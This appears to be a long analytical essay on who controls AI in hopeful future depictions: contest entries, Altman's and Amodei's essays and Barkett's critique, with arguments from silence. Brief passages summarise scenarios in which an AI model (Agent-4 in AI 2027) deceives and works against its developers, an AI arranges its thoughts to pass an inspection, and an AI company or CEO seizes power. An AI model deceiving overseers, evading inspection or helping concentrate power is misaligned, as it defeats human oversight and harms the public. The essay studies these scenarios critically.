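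Two years later, the superpowers adopt the Delhi Accords. They merge all the top AI projects into one international research effort, suppress advanced AI research outside it and control the supply of chips. By 2045, companies and individuals can use AI of nearly human ability through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on the project's computers. The project keeps the hardware and the code, and holds its most advanced designs in highly secure laboratories.

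In a few hundred words, the entry traces control of AI from private companies to national governments and then to an international project, and gives a reason for each move. It also points out that a government that wants to control AI has to control chips.

It is less clear who governs the merged project. Its research teams sensibly pursue different methods and look for flaws in one another's work, but someone must still appoint the director, decide which customers lose access and settle disagreements between the United States and China. If each superpower had a veto, the project might be unable to respond to an emergency. If a majority of countries could decide, the United States' former laboratories might end up working on something it opposed. People who propose a real international AI project face the same choices.

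The project presumably answers to the governments that created it, but its decisions affect everyone. An American who disliked a decision could vote for a different representative, who could try to get the government to raise it with the project. China's highest governing body is the Central Committee, now made up mostly of provincial governors. Someone in a country that never signed the Accords might have an API key but no influence over the project.

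The superpowers' motives may be the weakest part of the history. They cooperate because AGI will change the world so much that nobody can tell who would gain from it. The entry compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose fair rules because they do not know what position they will have in society. This reasoning would be more convincing if the laboratories were about equally good. A government that owned the best laboratory in 2040 would probably have a fair idea of its position, and would have the most to lose by sharing.

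### An AI in charge

*Core Central* openly puts an AI in charge of the world. In CSER's description, the largest supercomputer ever built lies underground in Marie Byrd Land, a part of Antarctica that no country claims. It houses Core Central, an AI that directs smaller "Cores" for each continent and region. Ordinary people rarely deal with Cores, which are too alien to talk to. Instead, they meet friendly AIs called Avatars, which work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats and receive instructions while they work.

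If an Avatar were the doctor for the woman with chest pain and began to favour one company's drugs overnight, a reader could guess that its new instructions had come from a Core, but not who had paid for the supercomputer, who maintained it or who could get into the building. By choosing unclaimed land, the team avoided giving the machine to any one country, but it is also hard to say which country's courts could order anyone to switch it off.

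The team gave Core Central an overseer, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation. Officers of this United Nations agency make sure that Core Central considers values and cultures from around the world in its decisions. This gives people some influence before a decision, but CSER does not mention Core Central having to justify its decisions afterwards or face any consequences.

The agency may not be very independent either. An AI system created it, and some of its officers are Avatars, which are in constant communication with the Cores they are supposed to check. The human officers might compensate for this if they could act alone, but they would need a way to find out what Core Central was doing without asking an Avatar.

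Core Central might also outlast the United Nations, the only body above it. The UN is an organisation of states, and the Future of Life Institute notes that this world eventually moves "beyond" nation states. The ending is also hard to reconcile with the contest's rules, since Aguirre had explained that there would be no world government in 2045.

CSER gives more credit for the world's safety to a vast increase in funding for alignment research, which began in the late 2020s. If that research had succeeded completely, Core Central would have the right goals, and a weak overseer might do no harm. But the team also invented the agency, so it evidently did not want to rely on alignment alone.

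In *To Light*, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, every human has a share of all resources, and wealth is almost perfectly even. Dove-shaped drones give away an AI-designed pill that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. If "all resources" includes data centres, everyone owns part of the compute, but, like the small shareholders in Means's study, they might have no say in who runs it.

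In Yass's scenario, every advanced AI laboratory must join an alliance that includes all the major powers before AGI arrives. Before anyone releases an AI, the alliance's inspectors try to read its predictions directly from its internal workings. They might ask, for example, whether there would still be humans on earth a hundred years after the AI had free use of the internet. If the AI predicted there would not be, the inspectors would tell world leaders, who could hardly go on racing to release it.

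This is a strong check on the people who build AI while they can still stop. It also requires methods of inspecting an AI's thoughts that did not exist in 2022, and Yass recognises that a clever AI might arrange its thoughts to pass the inspection. The alliance would be very powerful, since its members would decide what to ask and which answers were good enough.

After the release, the alliance's AI spreads around the world and takes account of each person's wishes so closely that Yass no longer considers it a separate agent. He calls it Peace. In a sense it is everybody's will, so nobody needs to control it.

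But someone had to decide how to combine eight billion people's wishes, many of which conflict. In the story, a convention agrees on a method after a week of relaxed discussion, a detail Yass meant partly as a joke. He has also wondered whether the method should take power away from people who love to cause suffering, if there are any. Whoever decided who those people were would have had more influence over the future than anyone else. And if Peace misunderstood somebody, it is hard to see where that person could complain.

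### Keepers without names

Some worlds are known mainly from short descriptions, which can leave it unclear who controls AI. *Hall of Mirrors*, another of the five third-prize winners, is set in a future where narrow AI, which does particular kinds of task, has transformed society. AGI also exists, but the Future of Life Institute says it is "kept at a distance from practically impacting the world". According to Wagner, most people in this world neither know nor care about the difference.

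Whoever is keeping the AGI at a distance must have a good deal of power. They could release it, use it in secret or sell it to one side in a war, and a public that had forgotten about it would be slow to notice. The blurb may leave them out only because it is short, and the full entry may identify them. But the phrase shows how easily a writer can describe the most important decision in a world without saying who made it.

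In an entry that Wagner lists as World-262, the government uses sortition, choosing officials from among the citizens by lottery, much as courts choose juries. Its authors, whom he describes as left-wing activists, tell part of their story in a four-page comic, which includes AI that lets people talk to animals.

Sortition, or choosing people by lottery, could be a good way to decide who controls AI. Unlike the managers in Means's study, the people chosen could not pick their own successors, and no company could spend years cultivating a future regulator, because nobody would know who that would be. But a baker put in charge of an AI laboratory for two years would depend on its engineers to explain its work. If she could not tell when they were misleading her, they would still be in control.

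## Who controls AI in essays by the leaders of AI companies

Unlike the contest teams, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei run companies that build the kind of AI systems they describe. In the autumn of 2024, a few weeks apart, both published essays about the good these systems could do. Altman (2024), in *The Intelligence Age*, predicted abilities that would have looked like magic to his readers' grandparents, and thought superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten, and also discussed poverty, peace and work.

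Few people know more than the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic about who owns the data centres, holds the weights and writes the instructions. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares their essays and concludes that both make OpenAI and Anthropic look necessary to a good future without showing them as businesses with investors and competitors.

### A future that seems to be coming anyway

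Barkett, who works at Columbia University, says the two men are producing a "sociotechnical imaginary", a picture of a good future, made possible by technology, that a large group of people comes to share. Institutions support the picture and leaders repeat it in public, until people stop seeing it as one possibility among several. The United States government promoted nuclear power in this way through its Atoms for Peace programme. Barkett takes the term from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who used it mainly to compare countries.

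People who accept such a picture of the future may also accept whoever claims to be building it. If atomic power is simply what comes next, it seems natural for atomic energy officials to be in charge of it, and odd to ask who chose them.

Barkett argues that a company can produce an imaginary much as a government can. He finds a company's more worrying because a democratic government must answer to the public whose future it describes, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no such formal duty. Promises about a technology can also be partly self-fulfilling, since they attract the money and talented people the technology needs.

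An imaginary is a picture of the future that people share, so two essays can't be one by themselves. Barkett accepts this and treats the essays as attempts to create one. He has no evidence about how readers responded, so his claim that the essays "foreclose" other futures describes only how Altman and Amodei wrote them. Readers may still have found it easy to imagine other futures.

### Four things the essays have in common

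Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording presents the world, what the text leaves out, and how both relate to the author's position. He chose essays of the same kind by the heads of two rival companies. Rivals have reasons to sound different, so whatever their essays share may come from the position both companies are in. He found four "rhetorical operations" in both leaders' essays.

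In the "self-exemption move", an author distances himself from people who hype AI, then makes enormous predictions of his own. Amodei writes that he is often put off by leaders of AI companies who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He then predicts the end of most cancer and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

"Teleological naturalization" means presenting a series of decisions as the direction of history. Altman places the Intelligence Age after the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, as though it were simply the next stage. Amodei argues that ordinary intuitions about fairness eventually lead to democracy and that AI offers a way to get there sooner. Readers could easily forget that this history depends on people's decisions, such as the decision to spend billions of dollars on chips.

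In a "qualified acknowledgment", a writer admits a problem and immediately explains why it doesn't undermine their hopeful picture. For example, Altman accepts that AI will change people's jobs, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

The fourth operation, "implicit indispensability", has the most to do with control.

### How "we" comes to include a company

Amodei hopes that AI will help to rid poor countries of malaria, a hope nearly every reader will share. If powerful AI is the fastest way to do this, and only a few companies can build it, those companies start to seem necessary. Amodei mentions no other organisation that might do the job, such as a public laboratory. Anyone who wants to stop the companies then seems to be leaving children to die of malaria. Barkett calls this last step the "humanitarian pivot", because the critics rather than the companies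 now have to justify themselves.

Readers also believe the author about AI because he runs an AI company. The future they now believe in makes his company more important, without his having to say so.

According to Barkett, the word "we" has some of the same effect, because it shifts between humanity and the company without any sign that its meaning has changed. In a passage that appears in VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon*, Altman writes that "humanity discovered an algorithm" that could learn from any data. He also writes that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, worked and improved with scale, "and we dedicated increasing resources to it", as quoted in Lockwood's *The Intelligence Age*, a page of notes on the essay. Those resources came from a few companies and their investors, and most of humanity could not get a copy of the weights.

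The "we" in *Machines of Loving Grace* changes meaning more often. When Amodei writes that we will have to fight if we want AI to favour democracy, he seems to mean citizens in general. A little later, "if we can do all this" refers to a plan that only a coalition of governments could carry out. He then writes that freedom's advocates may gain an advantage "if we design and build AI in the right way", which only developers can do. In his last sentence, we have the opportunity "to play some small role in making it real", and this "we" could be any of these groups.

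The word "we" matters more in these essays than it usually does, because it covers groups with different powers. A citizen who disagrees with Anthropic about how to build AI can't build it differently, and a sentence that calls them both "we" makes the disagreement hard to see.

### Checking Barkett against the essays

Some of Barkett's claims about the texts are slightly wrong. For example, he writes that Amodei's essay mentions Anthropic twice, but it does so three times in the body and once in the acknowledgements. Four mentions are still very few for such a long essay, so the error hardly affects Barkett's argument.

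Barkett also writes that neither essay mentions competitors or the commercial side of AI. But Amodei states near the beginning that "powerful market forces" drive the development of AI. He also praises AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as perhaps the most powerful example so far of AI transforming biology. Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main competitors, built AlphaFold. Amodei doesn't name the company, which fits Barkett's general point that businesses stay out of sight, but an advertisement for Anthropic would probably have used another example.

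Barkett quotes Altman's "deep learning worked" as proof that the essay hides the choices companies made. He leaves out the end of the sentence, where "we" dedicate the resources. The full sentence includes a choice but obscures who made it, which weakens Barkett's argument about inevitability and strengthens his argument about "we".

A more serious problem is Barkett's claim that neither essay gives the state a legitimate role in shaping AI's future. Amodei writes that democracies "need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI enters the world, and builds a strategy around them.

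Barkett also dismisses Amodei's doubts too quickly. He sensibly asks whether an admission of uncertainty narrows the claims that follow or only makes the author look reasonable, and decides that Amodei's opening caveats fail this test. Amodei's later caveats do more to narrow his claims. Amodei is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, and he guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. His phrase "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, suggests a permanent victory for democracy, as Barkett complains, but Amodei also calls that victory "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

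Barkett compares only two essays, which is a small sample. He seems to have been the only reader, and someone else might sort the same sentences differently. Altman and Amodei are also not very independent of each other, since Amodei worked at OpenAI before founding Anthropic and could have read Altman's essay before finishing his own. Barkett grants that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the resemblance, but he doubts that they explain all of it because the resemblance extends beyond style.

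He has no comparison case, and suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next. Authors with no company would be just as useful a comparison. If running a frontier developer made people leave out the owners of AI, people who don't run one should leave them out less often. The worldbuilding contest gives some reason to doubt this. The HARMONIC AGI Team lost track of the firm that built its AGI, and in dw2's world the companies dissolved into a network, though neither entrant had an AI company to protect. Running a company may still affect how an author leaves the owners out, and readers have more reason to care when the author is one of the people left out.

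### Democracies in control

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei devotes one of his five main sections to peace and government. His hopes for both depend on a world in which "democracies control the most powerful AI".

Amodei calls his plan an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment away from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior, and it would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy. More and more countries would join, until the worst adversaries were so isolated that they would be better off accepting the same offer. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, which Barkett also uses to explain what an imaginary is.

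Amodei's plan gives answers to some of the seven questions. The coalition would decide which countries share in the benefits of AI, so it would have much of what Ribot and Peluso call access control. A country that needed the new medicines would have to support the coalition's strategy to be sure of getting them, even if its voters opposed that strategy. Amodei also explains roughly how the arrangement would come about, which many contest teams found hard to do for their own scenarios.

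An organisation such as an army, a ministry or a company has to hold model weights on a democracy's behalf. Amodei expects "close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments", but doesn't explain what happens if they stop cooperating. He thinks propaganda probably wouldn't be necessary, but a future president might disagree and order a company to flood a rival country with it. If the company refused, either the company or the government might prevail.

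In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei summarises powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His summary leaves out the data centre's owner and anyone who could alter or stop the AI against the owner's wishes.

The same gap appears in details such as Amodei's suggestion that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could help poor countries grow as fast as East Asia once did. He worries about how to respect those countries' right to decide for themselves. Suppose Malawi adopted such a system and ran it on rented computers in Virginia. If the advice suddenly changed, the Malawian government would be in the same position as the hospital whose AI began to send patients home early, but with its whole economy at stake.

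He also imagines everybody having an AI in their pocket that is superhumanly good at helping people undermine repressive governments and that dictators cannot block. Whoever supplied it would have to decide which governments were repressive. An elected government that had quarrelled with the supplier might fear being judged repressive.

Amodei mentions several possible economies for the long run, when human work may no longer be worth paying for, and says that all of them have "tons of possible problems". In one, AI systems do business with each other and give resources to people based on what the systems think makes sense to reward. He says their judgment would ultimately derive from human values. Whoever chose those values would therefore indirectly decide how the AIs distributed resources.

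Near the end of the essay, Amodei discusses Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, in which a man from the Culture defeats the emperor of a brutal society at the game it uses to choose its leaders. Amodei writes that the Culture rests on principles "not unlike those I've laid out here". He doesn't mention the Minds, the AIs that run the Culture, so a reader who knew the Culture only from this essay would probably think it was a democracy.

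In his shorter essay, Altman warns that if AI remains scarce, countries could fight wars over it and it could become a tool for rich people, according to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*. He proposes making computing cheaper, which takes a lot of chips and energy. This might well prevent those outcomes, but it would widen access to AI without settling who runs it. The proposal also serves Altman's interests, since his company needs more chips than almost anyone.

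### What changed by 2026

Altman's next major essay on the subject, *The Gentle Singularity*, appeared in June 2025. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025) quotes a line from it that begins "Humanity is close to building digital superintelligence". Altman was still crediting humanity with work that a handful of companies were doing.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes the dangers that his earlier essay had assumed away. One of the five it lists is that a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" might use AI to seize power over the whole world. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, Amodei also names AI companies themselves as a risk, ranking them after authoritarian governments. He writes that they control large data centres, train the leading models and know best how to use them, and that some are in daily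 contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could "brainwash".

This answers several of the seven questions about the present, and it comes from someone whose own company fits the description. But it is a warning about what AI companies might do wrong, and it doesn't identify who will have the data centres and the hundreds of millions of users if everything goes well.

Amodei comes closer to describing the good outcome in another passage, quoted by cyanbane in *soup of numbers and operations*, where he writes that the people leading AI's economic boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power". He points to Rockefeller and Carnegie, who felt that they owed something to society. Wealth is much easier to give away than power. Rockefeller gave enormous sums to universities and medical research, but the Supreme Court had to break up Standard Oil in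 1911. An AI company that wanted to give away its power would have to find somebody able to run its models, and then trust them not to misuse that power.

In the January essay, Amodei still treats the arrival of powerful AI as almost inevitable. He calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", and describes the recipe for powerful AI as so simple that it almost emerges by itself from data and computing power. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* objects that he presents the commercial race as an outside force when leaders like him are choosing to take part in it. Barkett found something similar in the 2024 essays.

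Amodei's June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits try to rouse because an army is cutting down his forest. The comparison makes a fair point about speed. But the army in the novel has a commander, while Amodei writes that AI "is advancing at a lightning pace" without saying who is advancing it.

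Three months later, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, though he still hopes for cures, abundance and a "renaissance of democracy and freedom". He prints one sentence in bold: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Only developers improve the capabilities of AI models, so "we" clearly means developers here. In the next sentence, "we" must use the time gained wisely, and this "we" could again mean everybody.

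Anthropic is also much more prominent in this essay. Amodei writes that it has tried to build AI carefully "and succeed commercially", and he makes promises on its behalf, such as letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He adds that society must have a say in how people use the technology. Most of this concerns the next few years, and it does not settle who should run the most capable systems in 2045.

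These essays count against the strongest version of Barkett's argument. His title calls the imaginary "compulsory", and he thinks the position of companies like Anthropic encourages their leaders to use the vision to hide the business. But Amodei named AI companies as a danger in January 2026, though he was in the same position as in October 2024. The essays are consistent with Barkett's more careful claim that the companies' position is one influence among several.

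The argument that Anthropic is necessary also remains, and Amodei now makes it openly. He writes that if Anthropic and others like it did not build AI, humanity would lose the benefits or authoritarian powers would end up with the technology. This repeats the humanitarian pivot and adds a threat. Because he states the argument plainly, a critic can dispute it, for example by asking why an international laboratory could not build AI instead.

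### Why an author might leave out his own company

The simplest explanation is that the essays help to sell something. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler wondered why Altman had published *The Intelligence Age* when he did. He suggested that it might help to close a funding round of more than $6 billion, though he also considered that Altman might just have had some free time. Investors and regulators may well prefer a company that is curing diseases to one that is trying to beat its competitors.

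Critics have made similar arguments about the warnings. Quartz described *The Adolescence of Technology* as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf is willing to believe the concern is sincere, but asks why the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would protect established companies because new ones could not afford to follow them.

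Commercial interest probably explains part of how Amodei writes about Anthropic, but it could explain either essay. He could leave the company out to hide his business interest, or include it and warn readers about it to advertise how responsible it is. Commercial interest therefore can't explain why he did the first in 2024 and the second in 2026.

Barkett accepts the commercial explanation but considers it incomplete. He adds that such essays also create the role of trusted guardian of humanity's technological future, which their writers then fill. He argues that disclosure rules might be a sufficient remedy if the essays were only publicity, but that if they help give companies their authority, companies should have to appear in settings where they must present their interests as interests and where others can challenge them.

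In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic admitted how much it depends on its suppliers, a subject *Machines of Loving Grace* does not discuss. So a company can describe itself as a business in some detail when the law requires it. But a prospectus is for people deciding whether to buy shares, and a patient who wanted to know who could change her AI doctor's instructions would not think of looking there.

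Altman and Amodei may also have left out the owners of AI because they were writing about its benefits. This is a good defence of Altman, whose essay is about a thousand words long. It is a weaker defence of Amodei, who wrote roughly ten times as much, by Barkett's estimate, and discussed details such as the slowness of clinical trials and mosquitoes that cannot carry disease. He also chose government as one of his subjects, so the question of who would run the AI was relevant to his topic.

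Amodei explains Anthropic's place in the background of his essay as modesty. He writes that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits of AI, that too much "talking your book" is bad for the soul, and that it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own. Critics would have called the essay an advertisement if he had put Anthropic at the centre of the good future, but keeping it in the background led Barkett to find it hidden there.

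Amodei puts nobody in charge of the data centre. Modesty is a good reason to leave out Anthropic, but he could have given the job to a public agency or to a company that didn't exist yet.

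## What leaving out the controllers can and cannot show

A suspicious reader of *Machines of Loving Grace* might conclude that Amodei had never asked himself who should run the data centre. The same suspicion could fall on any hopeful depiction, and the reasoning behind it goes like this:

1. The depiction does not name the people who control AI.
2. An author who had thought about who controls AI would have named them.
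3. So the author had not thought about it, and simply assumed that it would work out.

Anyone can check whether a depiction names the controllers by reading it with the seven questions. The whole argument, however, depends on what a thoughtful author would have done, which is much harder to check. The conclusion also combines two accusations, that the author was thoughtless and that the author assumed something. The first can be true without the second, because an author who never thought about control might still have written a story in which nothing depends on who controls the AI.

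### When silence is evidence

Historians call this kind of reasoning an argument from silence, and many distrust it. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, discusses the story in which Sherlock Holmes infers that a racehorse's thief was someone the stable dog knew, because nobody mentions hearing the dog bark. Duncan points out that the dog might have been asleep or drugged, or that the witnesses might not have been listening. Holmes's inference is only probable, but he uses it to decide where to look for better evidence, which he then finds.

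Duncan also lists three conditions that the philosopher John Lange took from manuals of historical method: a surviving document does not mention the event, its author meant to list every event of that kind, and the author could not have overlooked this one. Hopeful depictions rarely meet the second condition, since no novelist sets out to describe every institution of 2045. A stock-market prospectus comes much closer, because a company has to disclose its serious risks. If Anthropic's prospectus had not mentioned any dependence on other companies' computers, investors could reasonably have concluded that there was none.

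The philosopher Timothy McGrew prefers to assess arguments from silence using probabilities. Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, sets out McGrew's three questions: if the event had happened, how likely is it that the author would have noticed it, that an author who noticed it would have written it down, and that the record would have survived and be known to historians? Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly the chance that a real event would have left a record historians know about. If each is 0.9, that chance is about 73%, and a historian who began at even odds and finds no record should become 79% confident that the event never happened. If each is 0.67, the historian's confidence should stay below 60%.

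With depictions of the future, the event in doubt is the author thinking about who controls AI. Nobody can do that without noticing, so the remaining questions are whether the author would have written the answer down and whether the reader has seen everything the author wrote.

Milstead's main example is the Victorian critic Walter Cassels, who argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Cassels's evidence was that Eusebius, a later historian, never reports Papias mentioning them. He had to infer first that Papias never mentioned the Gospels, and then that Papias did not know them, so his argument depends on six probabilities instead of three. Milstead calculates that if each is 0.6, the argument has almost no force.

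The complaint that a contest entry such as *Hall of Mirrors* doesn't say who controls its AI has the same weakness if it is based on the organisers' blurb, because the blurb may leave out an answer the team gave.

### How far silence should move a reader

Bayes' rule tells a reader how much to change a belief in response to evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a belief is true divided by the chance that it is false:

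odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ its probability if the belief is false)

Suppose a reader starts at even odds that an author never examined who controls AI, then sees that the author's depiction leaves the controllers out. Perhaps nine in ten authors who never examined the question leave them out, while the tenth needs a boss or a villain for the plot. Perhaps six in ten authors who did examine it also leave them out, because they are writing about something else. Dividing 0.9 by 0.6 gives 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to one. The reader's belief that the author never examined the question rises from 50% to only 60%.

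Suppose instead that someone asked the author directly who controlled the AI, and the author still did not say. Nearly everyone with an answer would have given it, so the probability that such an author would leave it out might fall from 0.6 to 0.1. The odds are then nine to one, and the reader should be 90% confident that the author had no answer.

| Situation | Chance of silence if the author never examined control | Chance of silence if the author did | Belief that the author never examined it |
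|---|---|---|---|
| The author chose what to write about | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| The same, but the reader has only a summary that drops half of such details | 0.95 | 0.8 | 54% |
| Somebody asked the author directly | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |

These figures are invented, but they show why a reader needs to know how often careful authors leave out the controllers. Even if every careless author left them out, the 60% would rise only to 62.5%.

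The starting odds matter too. Nick Bostrom spent many pages of *Superintelligence* (2014) on whether one project could use AI to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. A reader who knows this might start with a 5% chance that he had never examined who would control advanced AI. The omission of controllers from his later book *Deep Utopia* should raise that to only about 7%.

The teams in the Future of Life Institute's contest all answered the same prompts, none of which asked about owners. Their silence about control therefore partly has a common cause, which makes five silent entries much weaker evidence than five independent ones. If five authors had written independently, and either all or none of them had examined control, their silence would raise the probability that none had from 50% to 88%.

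Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, studied what people infer when someone ignores a question. They begin with Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot, which orbits the sun and is too small to see from earth. Nobody would have reported seeing it even if it existed, so the lack of reports is no evidence either way. But if someone says nothing when a partner accuses them of having an affair, their silence is some evidence of one, because an innocent person would probably deny it.

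In their main experiment, 325 people in Britain read eight short dialogues about a politician who ignored a question about a tax reform. The politician was either the finance minister or a very junior member of parliament, and was either in Parliament, where lying was illegal, or walking down the street. When the question was whether the reform had made the country richer, participants took the silence as a sign that it had not. They drew this conclusion more strongly about the minister than about the junior member, and more strongly in Parliament than in the street. A Bayesian model predicted the average answers in the eight situations almost perfectly. The experiment did not test whether people would be right to draw such conclusions about real politicians.

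Young and colleagues explain a knowledgeable person's silence as a conflict between wanting people to believe something and not wanting to lie. This makes the heads of AI companies an awkward case for the argument from silence. If Altman ignored a direct question about who could change ChatGPT's instructions, most people would suspect that he knew the answer and disliked it, not that he had never considered the subject. Expertise therefore makes concealment a more plausible explanation for silence. A novelist with no connection to the industry is more likely not to have thought about the question.

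However, Altman and Amodei each chose the subject of his own 2024 essay. Neither was ignoring a question, so those omissions belong in the first row of the table.

### Authors who say who is in charge

If thoughtful authors usually name the controllers, there should be depictions that do. *AI 2027* is one of the most detailed.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads the race to build AGI. In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the company's best model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. The White House responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of government employees and company leaders. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs off when his employees protest.

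In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, catches the copies telling contradictory lies, and shuts the model down. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the American government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of the five leading rivals and sell off most of their compute.

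This answers most of the seven questions, including who has the computers, who wrote the model's instructions, who can stop the model and how the arrangement came about. The main gap is accountability. Ten people cast votes that may decide humanity's future, and one changed vote would have produced a tie, but the public has no clear way to question or remove the voters.

The AI Futures Project itself later raised concerns about this gap. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), a story written for the project, begins by looking back at the slowdown ending and calls the extreme consolidation of power into the committee a "less-than-desirable component". Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview about the project's latest scenario, go further and describe *AI 2027* as ending in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Readers could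 make this criticism because *AI 2027* specifies who was on the committee and what it could do.

Kastner's story returns to OpenBrain in July 2027 and makes clear that one man, the chief executive, controls AI and answers to nobody. The AI Futures Project states that it assumes he is power-hungry, and leaves readers to decide how doubtful that is. One reader's comment lists situations the story does not cover, including a president in place of the chief executive, a power struggle inside a small committee, and rival companies where only some of the leaders are power-hungry. The project addressed part of this list in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where two competitors are a month behind OpenBrain.

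*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios with two endings each. CFG designed the scenarios to differ in how quickly AI improves and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop it. CFG also warns that power may become concentrated among model developers, chip suppliers and data-centre owners.

Even so, CFG describes the controllers more fully when things go wrong. In "Plateau", AI progress slows and smaller models run on phones and laptops. One of its endings, "Decentralised mayhem", follows a company that releases a model's weights, the researchers who break its safeguards, the criminals who use the result, and the governments that ban the release of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In the happier ending, "A bright winter", AI feels "truly democratised" by 2029 because people can use it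 everywhere. CFG mentions that the biggest companies survived the crash in AI shares, but does not describe what power they still have or who could stop them if they misused it.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also wrote about both danger and success. His book *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a tale in which a company's secret "Omega Team" builds AGI and uses it to take over the world. The tale, also published separately as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), names the team, its employer and the chief executive whose dream they pursue. The book later describes twelve possible outcomes and considers questions such as whether humans are in control in each. In the "benevolent dictator" outcome, an AI runs society by strict rules that most people welcome. In the "enslaved god" outcome, people confine an AI and can use it for good or ill. In the "egalitarian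 utopia" outcome, people have abolished property and receive a guaranteed income.

In Tegmark's enslaved god outcome, humans control the AI, but the classification doesn't specify which humans. They could be an elected assembly, an army or the Omega Team, and Tegmark recognises that the result depends on who they are. The egalitarian utopia also leaves open who runs the data centres, which someone has to do even if nobody owns them.

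A hopeful depiction can also specify who controls AI. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), subtitled *Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly under an international deal. According to a commentator's summary, *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, governments would enforce the deal by tracking chips, monitoring data centres and controlling training runs, which they would have the right to audit. The aim is for no laboratory or country to have exclusive control. Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy would still roughly double every year, so the plan specifies who would control AI and still includes abundance.

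The plan in *AI 2040* becomes less definite towards the end. In an Alignment Forum discussion of it, someone writing as one of its authors says that by the epilogue people should mostly hand the remaining problems over to AIs. They add that making AIs wise enough for this could be very difficult, and regret not having thought and written about it more carefully. Readers of the plan alone could only have guessed why it leaves this out, and a guess that its authors had not thought hard enough would have been partly right.

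### Careful authors who leave it out

These scenarios show that people who think about control often write about it, but they support the argument from silence less than they seem to. Many of the writers chose control as their subject, so counting only these works would overestimate how often people who think about control mention it. A fair test would start with authors known to have thought about control and count how many left it out of a depiction.

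Nobody seems to have done this, but some authors already mentioned would count against the argument. Bostrom thought about control at length and then largely set it aside. CFG made control one of two variables and still let the companies fade from a happy ending. Tegmark's institute ran a contest without asking entrants who owned the AI, five years after his book sorted possible futures partly by who was in control. People other than Tegmark designed the contest's prompts, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody at the institute had considered control.

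Whether a work says who controls advanced AI may depend more on its format than on how carefully its author thought. Before writing *AI 2027*, its authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis. They write that the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing AI. A player who represents the President has to know what the President can order, but a writer can describe a good breakfast in 2045 without knowing that.

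### Innocent reasons for silence

Brooks (2017), in *Arguments From Silence*, accepts that a historian may infer from silence that something did not exist, but warns against ignoring how people write. A text may be too short to mention something. Members of every profession or other close-knit group also feel no need to say certain things. People who discuss AI risk every day might leave out the controllers because all their friends know the problem, and an outsider would then wrongly conclude that they had overlooked it.

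A word limit excuses leaving out the controllers only in some works. The second section's sentence about a health ministry that ran its own copy of an AI answers several of the seven questions in 22 words. That is almost a tenth of a contest answer, but only about a hundredth of the space that teams had for their stories. If length were the main reason for leaving out the controllers, long works should usually include them, but *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is long, does not.

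The prompts are a better excuse for the contest teams to leave out the controllers. An entrant who answers the thirteen questions well has done what the organisers wanted, and may lose marks by also answering one they didn't ask.

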